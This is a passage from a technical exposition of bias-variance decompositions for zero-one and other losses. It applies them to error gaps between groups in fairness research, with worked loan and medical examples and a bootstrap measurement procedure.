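
James defines bias and variance as Domingos does, and adds two quantities to account for the error. The systematic effect is the error rate of the main prediction minus that of the optimal prediction. The variance effect is the learner's error rate minus that of its main prediction. In the loan example, "repay" is both the optimal prediction and the 70% learner's main prediction, so the systematic effect is 0. The variance effect is 0.18, the increase in error from variance calculated in the previous section. Robert Tibshirani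 had proposed almost the same split in 1996, under the name "aggregation effect".

The table lists the contributions of noise, bias and variance, in that order.

| | 70% learner (error 0.38) | 30% learner (error 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Kong | no noise term; 0 + 0.38 | no noise term; 1 − 0.38 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.21 | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21 |
| Breiman | 0.20 + 0 + 0.18 | 0.20 + 0.42 + 0 |
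| Domingos | 0.08 + 0 + 0.30 | −0.08 + 1 − 0.30 |
| James, Tibshirani | 0.20 + 0 + 0.18 | 0.20 + 0.60 − 0.18 |

With two classes, James's effects follow from Domingos's formula by rearrangement. The learner's expected loss is $N+(1-2N)\,P_D(y\neq y_*)$, and the proof in the previous section showed that $P_D(y\neq y_*)=B+(1-2B)V$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]=N+(1-2N)\bigl[B+(1-2B)V\bigr].$$

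The systematic effect is $(1-2N)B$ and the variance effect is $(1-2N)(1-2B)V$. On an unbiased example, the loss is $N+V-2NV$. Domingos subtracts the $2NV$ from the noise, while James subtracts it from the variance. The two decompositions are identical when there is no noise.

James also notes that Domingos's formula only looks additive, because $c_1=(1-2B)(1-2V)$ and $c_2=1-2B$ both depend on the quantities they are meant to combine. With more than two classes, the coefficients can be misleading. In one of James's examples, three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a learner predicts them on 10%, 50% and 40% of training sets respectively. Its main prediction is the second class, which isn't optimal, so in Domingos's formula $c_2$ is −0.2 and the variance of 0.5 seems to lower the loss by 0.1. But the variance raises the learner's error rate, which is 0.71 and would be 0.60 if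 it always predicted the second class. The formula still gives the right total, because removing the variance would also change $c_1$.

The effects add up for absolute loss too, where Domingos's formula fails. The three learners that predicted payment delays in the previous section had the same bias and variance but expected losses of 4/3, 2 and 8/3. Their common main prediction has a loss of 2, so their variance effects are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. The effects add up for any loss because James defines each one as the difference between two successive errors. Computing the variance effect therefore requires the true outcomes, whereas variance can be computed from the predictions alone.

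### How much the choice matters in practice

James compared the definitions on simulated data with 26 classes and a Bayes error of 23.1%. A decision tree trained on 100 different training sets had an average error rate of 33.5%.

| Percentage points of error | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Kong | none | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 14.9 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Breiman | 23.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
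| James (effects) | 23.1 | 2.2 | 8.2 |

By the first definition, the tree's errors are almost entirely bias, which suggests using a more flexible model. By the other three, variance adds much more error than bias does. Most of the discrepancy comes from noise, which the first definition has no term for.

On the six datasets James examined, variance and the variance effect usually rose and fell together across classifiers, with a median correlation of 0.81. The median correlation between bias and the systematic effect was 0.97. A researcher who only wants to rank classifiers may therefore not need to worry much about these distinctions.

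Choosing a remedy is harder, even with the right definitions. On a dataset of skin diseases, James estimated a systematic effect of 2.3 points and a variance effect of 2.9 points for a tree with ten leaves, and inferred that a smaller tree might do better. But a five-leaf tree James had also tried had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 7.1% for the ten-leaf tree. The smaller tree removed the harmful variance but raised the systematic effect to 8.8 points. A tree of intermediate size could still have had a lower error rate than both. The larger term identifies the larger source of the current error, but a change aimed at that term won't always reduce the total error most.

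### Heskes's impossibility theorem

James recognised that for most losses, reasonable requirements for bias and variance conflict with having terms that simply add up. Heskes worked out which losses escape the conflict. In symbols, a loss has a clean decomposition if, for every distribution of outcomes and predictions,

$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]=E_t[L(t,y_*)]+L(y_*,y_m)+E_D[L(y_m,y)].$$

This is Domingos's formula with both coefficients fixed at 1.

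The losses that satisfy it belong to a family named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. Take a smooth, strictly convex function $F$, which is one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and draw its tangent at the prediction $y$. The Bregman divergence is the height of the graph above that tangent at the outcome $t$:

$$D_F(t,y)=F(t)-F(y)-F'(y)(t-y).$$

With $F(y)=y^2$, this is squared loss. A g-Bregman divergence first applies an invertible transformation $g$ to both the outcome and the prediction, as in the squared difference between their logarithms. Heskes proved that if a continuous, nonnegative loss is zero only for a perfect prediction and has a clean decomposition, it must be a g-Bregman divergence. The converse needs extra conditions, because some g-Bregman divergences have no clean decomposition when the predictions are probabilities that must sum to 1.

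In the proof, the predictions change but the main prediction stays the same. The bias then can't change, so the expected loss and the variance must change by the same amount, whatever the outcome is. Suppose the outcome is 5 and two equally likely predictions change from 1 and 3 to 0 and 4. Under squared loss, the main prediction stays at 2, the expected loss rises from 10 to 13, and the variance rises from 1 to 4. Their difference, the bias, stays at 9.

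Absolute loss fails this test. If three equally likely predictions move from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 9, the median stays at 2 and the bias at 3, but the expected loss rises from 3 to 11/3 and the variance from 2/3 to 8/3.

Heskes applies the test to infinitesimal movements and shows that the part of the loss involving both $t$ and $y$ must be a product of a function of $t$ and a function of $y$ (or a sum of such products, if outcomes have several dimensions). For squared loss, $(t-y)^2=t^2-2ty+y^2$, that part is $-2ty$. Requiring the loss to be nonnegative, and zero only when $t=y$, leaves only the g-Bregman divergences.

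Heskes's theorem doesn't quite establish the paper's conclusion that zero-one loss has no clean decomposition. The theorem assumes a continuous loss, and its proof changes predictions by tiny amounts, which is impossible when the only predictions are "repay" and "default". The paper gives no separate proof for class labels.

The conclusion is nevertheless correct, as a small example proves. Suppose a learner predicts "default" on 60% of training sets and "repay" on 40%. If the main prediction is "default", the variance is 0.4. For a borrower who is certain to repay, the bias is 1, so the terms add up to 1.4, but the error rate is 0.6. If the main prediction is "repay", the variance is 0.6. For a borrower who is certain to default, the bias is 1, so the terms add up to 1.6, but the error rate is 0.4. The main prediction can't depend on the outcome, so neither choice makes the terms add up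 to the error rate for both borrowers.

Kohavi and Wolpert's decomposition avoids this by allowing a main prediction between the two classes, such as 0.4. This is also why it assigns bias to an optimal classifier.

### Scoring probabilities instead of decisions

Many classifiers estimate a probability before they choose a class, so researchers can score the probability instead of the class. The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Both scores have clean decompositions. For outcomes of 1 and 0, cross-entropy equals the Bregman divergence with $F(y)=y\log y+(1-y)\log(1-y)$.

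Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short derivation for the whole family. Pfau posted an earlier version online in 2013 and notes that the result was already known. The derivation first separates the noise, using the mean outcome as the optimal prediction, and then splits the remaining loss around the main prediction. The main prediction is the value at which the slope of $F$ equals the average of its slopes at the learner's predictions, so it need not be the mean of those predictions. For cross-entropy with two classes, it is found by averaging the log-odds.

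Suppose 80% of applicants repay, and a learner is equally likely to estimate that rate as 50% or 90%. Under cross-entropy, the main prediction comes from averaging the log odds of the two estimates. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the average corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Under the Brier score, the main prediction is the mean of the two estimates, 70%.

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
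|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.619 |

In both rows the terms add up without coefficients, and the noise doesn't depend on the learner. These are advantages if a bank uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to set interest rates. But a single confident mistake can dominate cross-entropy. If a model gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens, the loss is infinite, so cross-entropy can't sensibly score a learner that outputs only classes.

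A bigger problem arises when the bank only decides whether to lend. Friedman (1997) showed in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality* that better probability estimates can lead to worse decisions. Suppose again that 80% of applicants repay, and that the bank predicts "repay" whenever the estimate is above 0.5. One learner always estimates 0.55. Another estimates 0.9 on 80% of training sets and 0.4 on the rest, so its average estimate is the true 0.8.

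| | Always 0.55 | 0.9 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The second learner is better by both probability scores, but its decisions are much worse because its estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.5 for one training set in five. The first learner's estimates are poor but always lead to the optimal decision.

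Friedman approximates the estimates by a normal distribution. The chance of missing the optimal prediction then depends only on how many standard deviations the average estimate lies from 0.5, and on which side. If the estimates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.19, about 30% of them fall below 0.5, as with the 70% learner. Halving the standard deviation lowers the error rate from 0.38 to about 0.29. If the estimates average 0.4 instead, halving the standard deviation raises the error rate from 0.62 to about 0.71. Friedman calls the position of the average relative to 0.5 the boundary bias, and uses it to explain why simple methods that estimate probabilities badly often classify as well as sophisticated ones.

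Domingos objects that this analysis covers only two classes and relies on the normal approximation. The example with 0.55 shows that the main point doesn't need the approximation. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, proposed that a covariance term missing from the usual formula can help explain Friedman's result.

### Main predictions that no model can make

Even a clean decomposition can mislead about whether a model is too simple. As Heskes reports, Gavin Brown and Riccardo Ali pointed out in 2024 that the main prediction may be one that no model of the chosen type can produce. Decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, are one example. Suppose one training set leads to a stump that predicts 0 for incomes below $20,000 and 1 above, and another leads to a stump that splits at $40,000 instead. Their average is 0 below $20,000, 0.5 between the two splits, and 1 above $40,000,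 which no single stump can match. Bias measures the error of this average, which may be lower than the error of the best single stump.

The same thing happens in classification. Dietterich and Kong trained decision trees on 200 simulated training sets in which a diagonal line separated two classes. Each split was horizontal or vertical, so a tree could only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The staircases differed between training sets, and the trees' majority vote followed the diagonal closely. On average, a tree misclassified 821 of 22,801 test points. Dietterich and Kong attributed 177 of these errors to bias and 644 to variance. They were surprised that the bias was so low for a model so poorly suited to the problem. Low bias therefore doesn't show that a model has the right form, since the errors of many ill-suited models may cancel out.

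### Consistency or additivity

Domingos defended the lack of additivity from the start. He thought researchers learn more by defining the terms once for all losses and working out how each loss depends on them than by redefining the terms for each loss so that they add up. The minus sign on biased examples supports this view, because it follows from the same definitions that give the ordinary formula for squared loss.

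Heskes's theorem strengthens the argument by showing that no clean decomposition exists for most losses. But the argument supports Domingos's definitions of bias and variance, which James shares, and not his way of dividing up the error. Domingos's formula has no separate term for the variance effect, which is needed to decide whether to stabilise a learner, or for the Bayes error, which is needed to compare how predictable two groups are. Chen and colleagues nevertheless based their analysis of error gaps on Domingos's version, including its noise coefficient.

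## What the theory says about error gaps between groups

Chen and colleagues average Domingos's formula over the members of each group separately. Write $\gamma_a$ for the expected loss of group $a$, where $a$ is 0 or 1, and let the optimal prediction depend on group membership as well as on the other features. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\gamma_a=\underbrace{E[c_1N(x)\mid a]}_{\bar N_a}+\underbrace{E[B(x)\mid a]}_{\bar B_a}+\underbrace{E[c_2V(x)\mid a]}_{\bar V_a},$$

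so the error gap is

$$\Gamma=\bigl|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\bigr|.$$

The proof averages the formula, which holds for every record, over the records in the group. The coefficients are Domingos's, so when the metric is the error rate, $\bar V_a$ is the group's net variance and $\bar N_a$ is a weighted average of its noise.

The differences between groups in noise, bias and variance can each be positive or negative, so they can cancel. For example, one group can have more noise and the other more bias, with no gap in error.

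### Three scenarios

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three scenarios in which the outcome and the model's prediction depend only on a person's features, not on group membership itself.

In one scenario, the gap comes from noise. Suppose applicants with steady incomes repay 95% of the time and applicants with irregular incomes repay 70% of the time. The optimal prediction is "repay" for everyone. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other have steady incomes, a model that makes this prediction has error rates of 10% and 25% for the two groups. The model is optimal and treats applicants with the same type of income identically, but the groups have different proportions of steady and irregular incomes.

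In another case, the gap comes from bias. Suppose a blood reading below 30 or above 90 indicates illness, and the model can use only one cutoff. In both groups, 20% of people have readings below 30. Another 20% of the second group have readings above 90, but no one in the first group does. A cutoff at 30 classifies everyone in the first group correctly but misclassifies 20% of the second. Chen and colleagues add that constraining a model to equalise errors usually works by increasing the bias on one group, so it makes sense only if the original bias is already as small as possible.

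In the remaining scenario, the two groups have the same distribution of features and the same relationship between features and outcomes. Their noise and bias are therefore equal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that any perceived gap is due to variance. Taken literally, though, their assumptions also rule out a difference in variance, because a model that ignores group membership makes the same prediction for everyone with the same features. Every such model has the same error rate in both groups, and only chance in the test sample can make the rates look different. For variance to differ, the model has to use group membership or the groups have to differ in their features. A bank that trained one model on 5,000 men and another on 200 women would meet the first condition.

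### Why unequal noise prevents equal error

Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns groups with unequal noise. No model can then have equal expected error in both groups unless it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. To prove it, set the gap to zero and rearrange:

$$\bar N_1-\bar N_0=(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1).$$

The left side isn't zero, so the right side can't be either. At least one group must therefore have some bias or variance, which the optimal classifier doesn't have.

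The argument for the error rate is simpler with Bayes errors, because $\bar N_a$ depends on the learner through $c_1$. No model's error rate in a group can be below that group's Bayes error, so if the two groups' error rates are equal, both must be at least as high as the larger Bayes error. The group that is easier to predict then has a higher error rate than necessary, with no benefit to the harder group.

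Suppose two groups have Bayes errors of 0.05 and 0.30. Equalising their error rates requires raising the first group's to at least 0.30. Reversing a random 28% of the optimal predictions for that group would do this. Chen and colleagues count such randomisation as added variance and call it unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness.

Adding a feature can narrow the gap, but only if it lowers the harder group's Bayes error by more than the easier group's. A feature that lowered both Bayes errors by 0.05 would improve the predictions but leave the difference between the two errors at 0.25.

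### A noise term that depends on the learner

Chen and colleagues write that when noise differs significantly between groups, at least part of the gap "may only be reduced by measuring additional variables". That advice depends on the noise term being unaffected by model choice and training data. This is true for squared loss but not for the error rate, as the same two groups show.

Suppose everyone in a group has the same noise, and the learner has no bias and a variance of 0.2 for each person. The learner then makes the optimal prediction for each person on 80% of training sets, so $c_1$ is 0.6.

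| | Bayes error 0.05 | Bayes error 0.30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted noise | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net variance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The formula assigns the whole gap of 0.15 to noise. Suppose the bank then collects enough data to eliminate the variance. The error rates fall to 0.05 and 0.30, so both groups are better off, but the gap grows by two thirds, to 0.25.

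This happens because a departure from the optimal prediction raises the error rate less when the outcome is hard to predict. It replaces a 5% chance of error with a 95% chance in the first group, and a 30% chance with a 70% chance in the second. The same variance of 0.2 therefore adds 0.18 to the first group's error rate and only 0.08 to the second's. If the learner is unbiased and has the same variance $V$ on everyone, the gap is $1-2V$ times the difference between the Bayes errors. In this example, the gap is 0.05 when the variance is 0.4 and 0.20 when the variance is 0.1. Under squared loss, equal variance adds the same amount to both groups' errors, so removing it leaves the gap unchanged.

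More data can narrow a gap or widen it, because the variance may fall more in one group than in the other. If the variance disappeared only in the harder group, the error rates would be 0.23 and 0.30, and the gap would shrink to 0.07. If it disappeared only in the easier group, the gap would grow to 0.33.

The weighted noise term can also be much too small. Suppose instead that the learner has no variance, is unbiased on the easier group, and is biased on 40% of the harder one. On those members $c_1$ is −1, so the harder group's weighted noise is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.06. Its bias is 0.40 and its error rate 0.46. The gap is now 0.41, with 0.40 from bias and 0.01 from weighted noise. Removing all the bias would still leave a gap of 0.25, although this split suggests that a more flexible model would close the gap almost completely.

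The rearranged formula from the previous section avoids both mistakes because its noise term is the full Bayes error. It assigns 0.25 of the gap to noise in both examples. In the first, the effect of variance is −0.10, and in the second, the effect of bias is 0.16. These numbers also give the change in the gap when the variance or the bias disappears.

### Comparing two models

Noise is hard to estimate, so Chen and colleagues look for a way to avoid estimating it. They argue that the noise terms cancel when a researcher compares the error gaps of two models, because noise doesn't depend on the model. A researcher who has estimated the variances could then work out how the models differ in bias.

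The argument is correct for squared loss but not for the error rate. The learner with a variance of 0.2 on both groups and a learner with no variance both have zero bias, and each has the same net variance in both groups. If the noise terms cancelled, the two learners would have equal error gaps, but the gap is 0.15 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A researcher who followed the argument would attribute the extra 0.10 to a difference in bias that doesn't exist.

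The reason is in their Appendix D, which proves that noise of the same size for everyone contributes nothing to the gap under squared loss. It adds that the noise terms do not cancel under zero-one loss because they depend on the coefficient. Suppose both groups have a Bayes error of 0.2, and an unbiased learner has a variance of 0 on one group and 0.3 on the other. The weighted noise terms are 0.20 and 0.08, even though the groups are equally hard to predict. Appendix D covers cancellation between groups, but the coefficient also depends on the learner, so it will usually differ between two models as well.

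For any single noisy record, the noise terms of two learners are equal only if both miss the optimal prediction equally often, in which case their expected losses are also equal and there is no difference to explain. In the rearranged formula, the Bayes errors do cancel between models, leaving the change in the combined effect of bias and variance. But the formula multiplies both by $1-2N$, so a researcher would still need to know the noise to convert that effect into an amount of bias.

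### False negative and false positive rates

Theorem 1 also covers the false negative and false positive rates. Here the true outcome is fixed at $y$, so the loss of the optimal prediction is 0 if it equals $y$ and 1 if it doesn't. Domingos's two-class proof then works as before, with a single outcome in place of an average over outcomes. The noise term becomes

$$\bar N_a(y)=E[c_1L(y_*,y)\mid A=a,\,Y=y],$$

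where $A$ is group membership and $Y$ the outcome. (Bias and variance must also be averages over members with outcome $y$. The printed theorem averages them over the whole group, which gives the wrong total.)

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), a paper on fairness in deep image classifiers, uses the same framework. It calls the noise term "irreducible label noise" and includes the false negative rate among the losses that the decomposition covers. But the noise term for false negatives can be reduced, since predicting the positive class for everyone brings the false negative rate to zero.

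Suppose half the members of a group have medical records that indicate an 80% chance of illness, and the other half have records that indicate a 30% chance. The optimal predictions are "ill" for the first half and "healthy" for the second. On average, 55 of every 100 members are ill, and 15 of those 55 are in the half predicted healthy, so the false negative rate is 15/55, or 27%.

| | Optimal predictions | "Ill" for everyone |
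|---|---|---|
| Noise term for false negatives | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Bias term for false negatives | 0 | 0.27 |
| False negative rate | 0.27 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.22 | 1 |
| Error rate | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Predicting "ill" for everyone makes the learner biased on the second half. This bias changes the sign of the noise term, so the bias and noise terms cancel exactly. The policy is bad, but its errors appear in the false positive rate and the overall error rate.

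The noise term for false negatives therefore depends heavily on which side of the cutoff people fall on. In the earlier example of professional and amateur thieves, the best possible rule had false negative rates of 1% in one group and 53% in the other. The decomposition assigns all of this difference to noise, although the Bayes error is 10% in both groups. It would be a mistake to tell the police to measure new features of the second group on the grounds that its outcomes are less predictable. Proposition 1 also matters much less here, because the bias it requires can equalise the false negative rates by lowering both.

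### The price of equal error

Proposition 1 shows that equal error has a price but not how high it is. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, derives a lower bound. Let $p$ be the population share of a group $b$, let $e_b^*$ be the group's error under the optimal rule, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error of everyone else divided by the error of group $b$. Than assumes that the features reveal who belongs to the group. Then for any model,

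$$\text{average error}\ \ge\ \begin{cases}\varepsilon\, e_b^* & \text{if }\varepsilon\le 1\\ \varepsilon\,(1-p)\,e_b^* & \text{if }\varepsilon>1.\end{cases}$$

The proof uses the model's average error, which is $p\,e_b+(1-p)\,\varepsilon\, e_b$ if its error on group $b$ is $e_b$. When $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the average error is at least $\varepsilon\, e_b$. When $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, dropping the first term gives the bound. In both cases $e_b$ is at least $e_b^*$.

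If the groups with Bayes errors of 0.05 and 0.30 are of equal size, the lowest possible average error is 0.175. Equal error means that $\varepsilon$ is 1, so the average error must be at least 0.30. Parity therefore lowers average accuracy by at least 12.5 percentage points, and the whole loss is in the easier group.

In this example, the bound is exact at parity but loose elsewhere. If the easier group's error must be at least half the harder group's, the bound is 0.15, which is uninformative because it is lower than the unconstrained optimum. A direct calculation shows that the average error is at least 0.225, since the harder group's error is at least 0.30 and the easier group's is therefore at least 0.15.

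Than's summary of the theorem, that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", is too strong. If both groups had a Bayes error of 0.2, the optimal rule would have equal errors and parity would not require any loss of accuracy. The theorem also requires the optimal rule to have a positive cost, so it gives no bound for the false negative rate alone, although Than lists that rate among the costs the framework covers.

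Than measures disparity by ratios because a difference of one percentage point is trivial between error rates of 50% and 51%, but means twice as many errors between 1% and 2%. The choice matters in the earlier example, where the harder group's error rate went from 1.7 to 6 times the easier group's when the variance disappeared. The ratio can grow even as the difference shrinks, if both error rates fall but the lower one falls by a larger proportion.

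Another of Than's theorems replaces $e_b^*$ with the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can achieve on group $b$, but the inequality and its proof are otherwise the same. In the blood-test example, no model with a single cutoff can have an error below 0.20 on the second group, so if the two groups have equal error, the average error must be at least 0.20. A model with two cutoffs would make no errors on either group. This theorem expresses the bias scenario of Chen and colleagues as a bound. Unlike the bound from noise, this bound can be removed by a better choice of model.

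### The best possible trade-off

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimate how accurate a classifier could be for each limit on the difference between groups, if its designer knew the population perfectly. They use this frontier between accuracy and fairness to measure aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data distribution. The distance between an actual classifier and the frontier is epistemic discrimination, which comes from choices made in developing the model.

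In the running example, if the designer can tell the two groups apart, the lowest average error with a gap of at most $\alpha$ is $0.30-\alpha/2$, for $\alpha$ up to 0.25. The learner with a variance of 0.2 has a gap of 0.15 and an average error of 0.305. The lowest average error with that gap is 0.225, from error rates of 0.15 and 0.30. Both groups could therefore have lower error rates without a wider gap, but the designer would have to deliberately keep the easier group's error at three times its minimum.

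With real data, nobody can search through all possible classifiers. Wang and colleagues instead describe a classifier by the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. With two groups and two classes, this takes only eight numbers. The features limit which sets of numbers a classifier could produce. For example, if they carried no information about group or outcome, the probabilities would have to be the same for every combination. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, published in the early 1950s, determines which sets are possible. Wang and colleagues use it in an algorithm that adds one constraint at a time and gives an upper limit on accuracy.

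In 2023 they compared this limit with existing methods for training fair classifiers, using the census data from the first section, the COMPAS records and two other datasets. The best methods came close to the limit, which suggests that new training methods had little left to gain on these datasets. But they treated each dataset as the entire population and tested classifiers on the same people used to train them, so the results leave out the error that comes from a limited sample. They also measured differences in false positive and false negative rates, and a classifier can be close to the limit for those without being close to it for the overall error rate.

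In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately created a difference in noise between groups. They erased each feature of men in the census data, and of white defendants in the COMPAS data, with a probability of 10%. For women and black defendants, they used probabilities of 10%, 50% and 70%. They then filled each blank with the most common value of that feature. As the erasures increased, the frontier fell, and so did the accuracy of the fair-training method they tested, even though the people and their outcomes were the same.

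Epistemic discrimination combines bias and variance, so a bank can't use it to tell whether it needs a more flexible model or more data. The method of Chen and colleagues aims at a finer diagnosis. Wang and colleagues list a finer breakdown as future work.

### What limited data do to the gap

According to Than's remaining theorem, learning from a finite sample still causes disparity when there is no noise and some rule predicts everyone perfectly.

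The proof constructs a difficult population in which everyone in group $b$ has the outcome 0. Everyone else belongs to one of at least $2n$ equally large categories, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and a coin toss decides the outcome of each category. The training examples can cover at most half of the categories. The learner can only guess on the others, so it is wrong half the time there, and its expected error outside group $b$ is at least 1/4. The ratio divides this error by the error on group $b$, or by a constant $c$ if the error on group $b$ is smaller than $c$. The divisor is never more than 1, so the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

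Equal error, however, means a ratio of 1, well above 1/4, so a learner that tossed a coin for everybody would satisfy the bound with no disparity. The construction does support the narrower claim that any learner with no errors on group $b$ must have an expected gap of at least 25 percentage points. This is a worst case because the number of categories grows with the training set. In a fixed population with finitely many categories, more data would eventually reveal them all.

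The theorem does not imply Than's further conclusion that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. The constant $c$ affects only how Than measures disparity and has no effect on the learner. The same construction gives an average error of at least $(1-p)/4$ for every sample size and every value of $c$, so no amount of data can guarantee a lower error over this whole class of problems, even without a fairness requirement.

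In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) get more informative results by assuming more structure. They study linear regression with squared loss, where a single model has to serve two groups, red and blue. This constraint is common in practice. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as commonly interpreted, forbids lenders to use different models for different groups.

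Suppose a model uses one feature, which has a mean square of 1 in both groups. The outcome doesn't depend on the feature in the red group, so the best slope there is 0, while the best slope in the blue group is 2. Apart from noise, a model with slope $s$ has an error of $s^2$ on the red group and $(s-2)^2$ on the blue group. If the designer weights the two groups equally, the best shared slope is 1, and each group has an error of 1.

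Suppose the designer estimates the slope from data and gets 1.1. The red group's error rises to 1.21 and the blue group's falls to 0.81. The average rises by only 0.01, but a gap of 0.40 opens between the groups. Fallah and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Near the best shared model, a small change in the model raises one group's weighted error about as fast as it lowers the other's. These changes cancel in the weighted average, leaving a much smaller increase proportional to the square of the estimation error.

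This shows a limitation of the expected gap as Chen and colleagues define it, because they average each group's error over training sets before taking the difference. If half the training sets gave a slope of 1.1 and half gave 0.9, both groups would have an expected error of 1.01 and the expected gap would be zero, even though every trained model would have a gap of 0.40 in favor of one group or the other. Fallah and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the features and with enough data, a given group has close to an even chance of a lower error than under the ideal shared model. The two groups can't both gain, because the ideal model has the lowest weighted error. An analysis based only on expected gaps would miss this redistribution of error between the groups.

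Fallah and colleagues' framework also helps explain what happens when one group has too few examples. It distinguishes a group's share of the sample from the weight the designer gives to its errors. In unweighted training, the share acts as the weight. If 90% of the examples are red, the best shared slope is 0.2, and the errors are 0.04 for the red group and 3.24 for the blue group. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would lead to the same slope, so the blue group's problem is bias, even though it looks like a shortage of data. Collecting more blue examples would lower the blue group's error by changing the proportions, but it would also raise the red group's error.

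Once the designer has set the weights separately, a shortage of blue examples makes the shared model less precise for both groups. Fallah and colleagues show that if the designer knows how widely the features vary in each group, the expected increase in error from this imprecision differs between groups only because of that variation, not because of their sample sizes. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 examples per group, the blue group's features varied 2.5 times as much as the red group's, and its error rose more. In another, the features varied equally but there were 50 red examples and 30 blue ones, and both groups' errors rose by about the same amount.

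The best way to divide a sampling budget between groups depends on the same quantities. In the simplest case, each group's sample size should be proportional to the product of its weight, the standard deviation of its outcome noise and the spread of its features. If two groups have equal weights and equal noise, but one has 2.5 times the feature spread, that group should supply 2.5 times as many examples.

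If the designer also has to estimate how the features vary, the error has an extra term that grows with the square of the distance between the two groups' ideal models. Fallah and colleagues call this term bias, but it shrinks as the samples grow, and under Domingos's definitions it would be mostly variance. Their bound on this term is smallest when the two samples are the same size, provided the features have similar tails in both groups. In their simulations, the best allocation of samples became more even as the groups' ideal models moved further apart. They find the same mechanisms in logistic regression, at least to leading order. There, a small shift in the estimated probabilities changes decisions only for people close to the cutoff, so its effect on a group's error rate depends on how many of the group's members are near it.

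## Experiments that retrain a model to measure bias and variance

To measure bias and variance from a single dataset, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original. They then retrain the learner on each new dataset.

### The bootstrap procedure

1. Split the records at random into training data and a test set. Domingos used two thirds of the records for training.
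2. Draw a bootstrap training set by picking $n$ records at random from the $n$ training records, putting each one back before the next draw. Some records appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Train the learner on this set and store its prediction for every test example. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 100 to 200 times.
4. For each test example $i$, take the most frequent prediction as the main prediction. Set the bias $b_i$ to 1 if the main prediction differs from the recorded outcome, and to 0 otherwise. The variance $v_i$ is the share of models whose prediction differs from the main one.
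5. For each group $a$, with $n_a$ test examples, calculate

$$\hat B_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a} b_i,\qquad \hat V_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a}(1-2b_i)\,v_i.$$

6. Repeat everything with new random splits, and report the average and the spread for each group.

Here is the calculation for a group of four applicants and five retrained models.

| Recorded outcome | Models predicting "repay" | Main prediction | Bias | Variance | Error rate |
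|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repay | 5 of 5 | repay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| repay | 4 of 5 | repay | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| default | 1 of 5 | default | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| default | 4 of 5 | repay | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average bias is 0.25 and the net variance is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2)/4 = 0.05, which add up to the average error rate of 0.30. With more than two classes, variance on a biased example reduces the error only to the extent that the predictions that differ from the main prediction are correct.

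The Python library mlxtend automates most of this with its function *bias_variance_decomp*, which draws 200 bootstrap sets by default. In its documentation, a decision tree that classifies iris flowers has a bias of 0.022 and a variance of 0.040, while a bagged ensemble of trees has the same bias and a variance of 0.026. The function returns averages over the whole test set, so a researcher who wants results by group has to run it separately on each group's test examples, with the same random seed so that the training sets match.

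The main prediction is unreliable when the models are almost evenly split. Suppose a learner would predict "repay" on 52% of all possible bootstrap sets. With 101 models, the majority will predict "default" about a third of the time, and with 1,001 models about a tenth of the time. Each such mistake switches the example's bias between 0 and 1. In a tie, Domingos's program picks the class with the lower number, which is arbitrary. With two classes, an odd number of models avoids ties.

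### Noise that looks like bias

Step 4 uses the recorded outcome in place of the unknown optimal prediction. As in the loan example, this makes noise look like bias, which can lead to the wrong remedy for a group. The two groups from the previous section have Bayes errors of 0.05 and 0.30, and the learner is unbiased with a variance of 0.2 for everyone.

| | Bayes error 0.05 | Bayes error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
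| True bias | 0 | 0 |
| True variance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Measured bias | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Measured net variance | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Error rate | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The learner's most frequent prediction is already optimal for everyone, so a more flexible model couldn't reduce its bias and might well increase its variance. A researcher who mistook the measured bias for true bias would wrongly conclude that the model is too simple for the second group.

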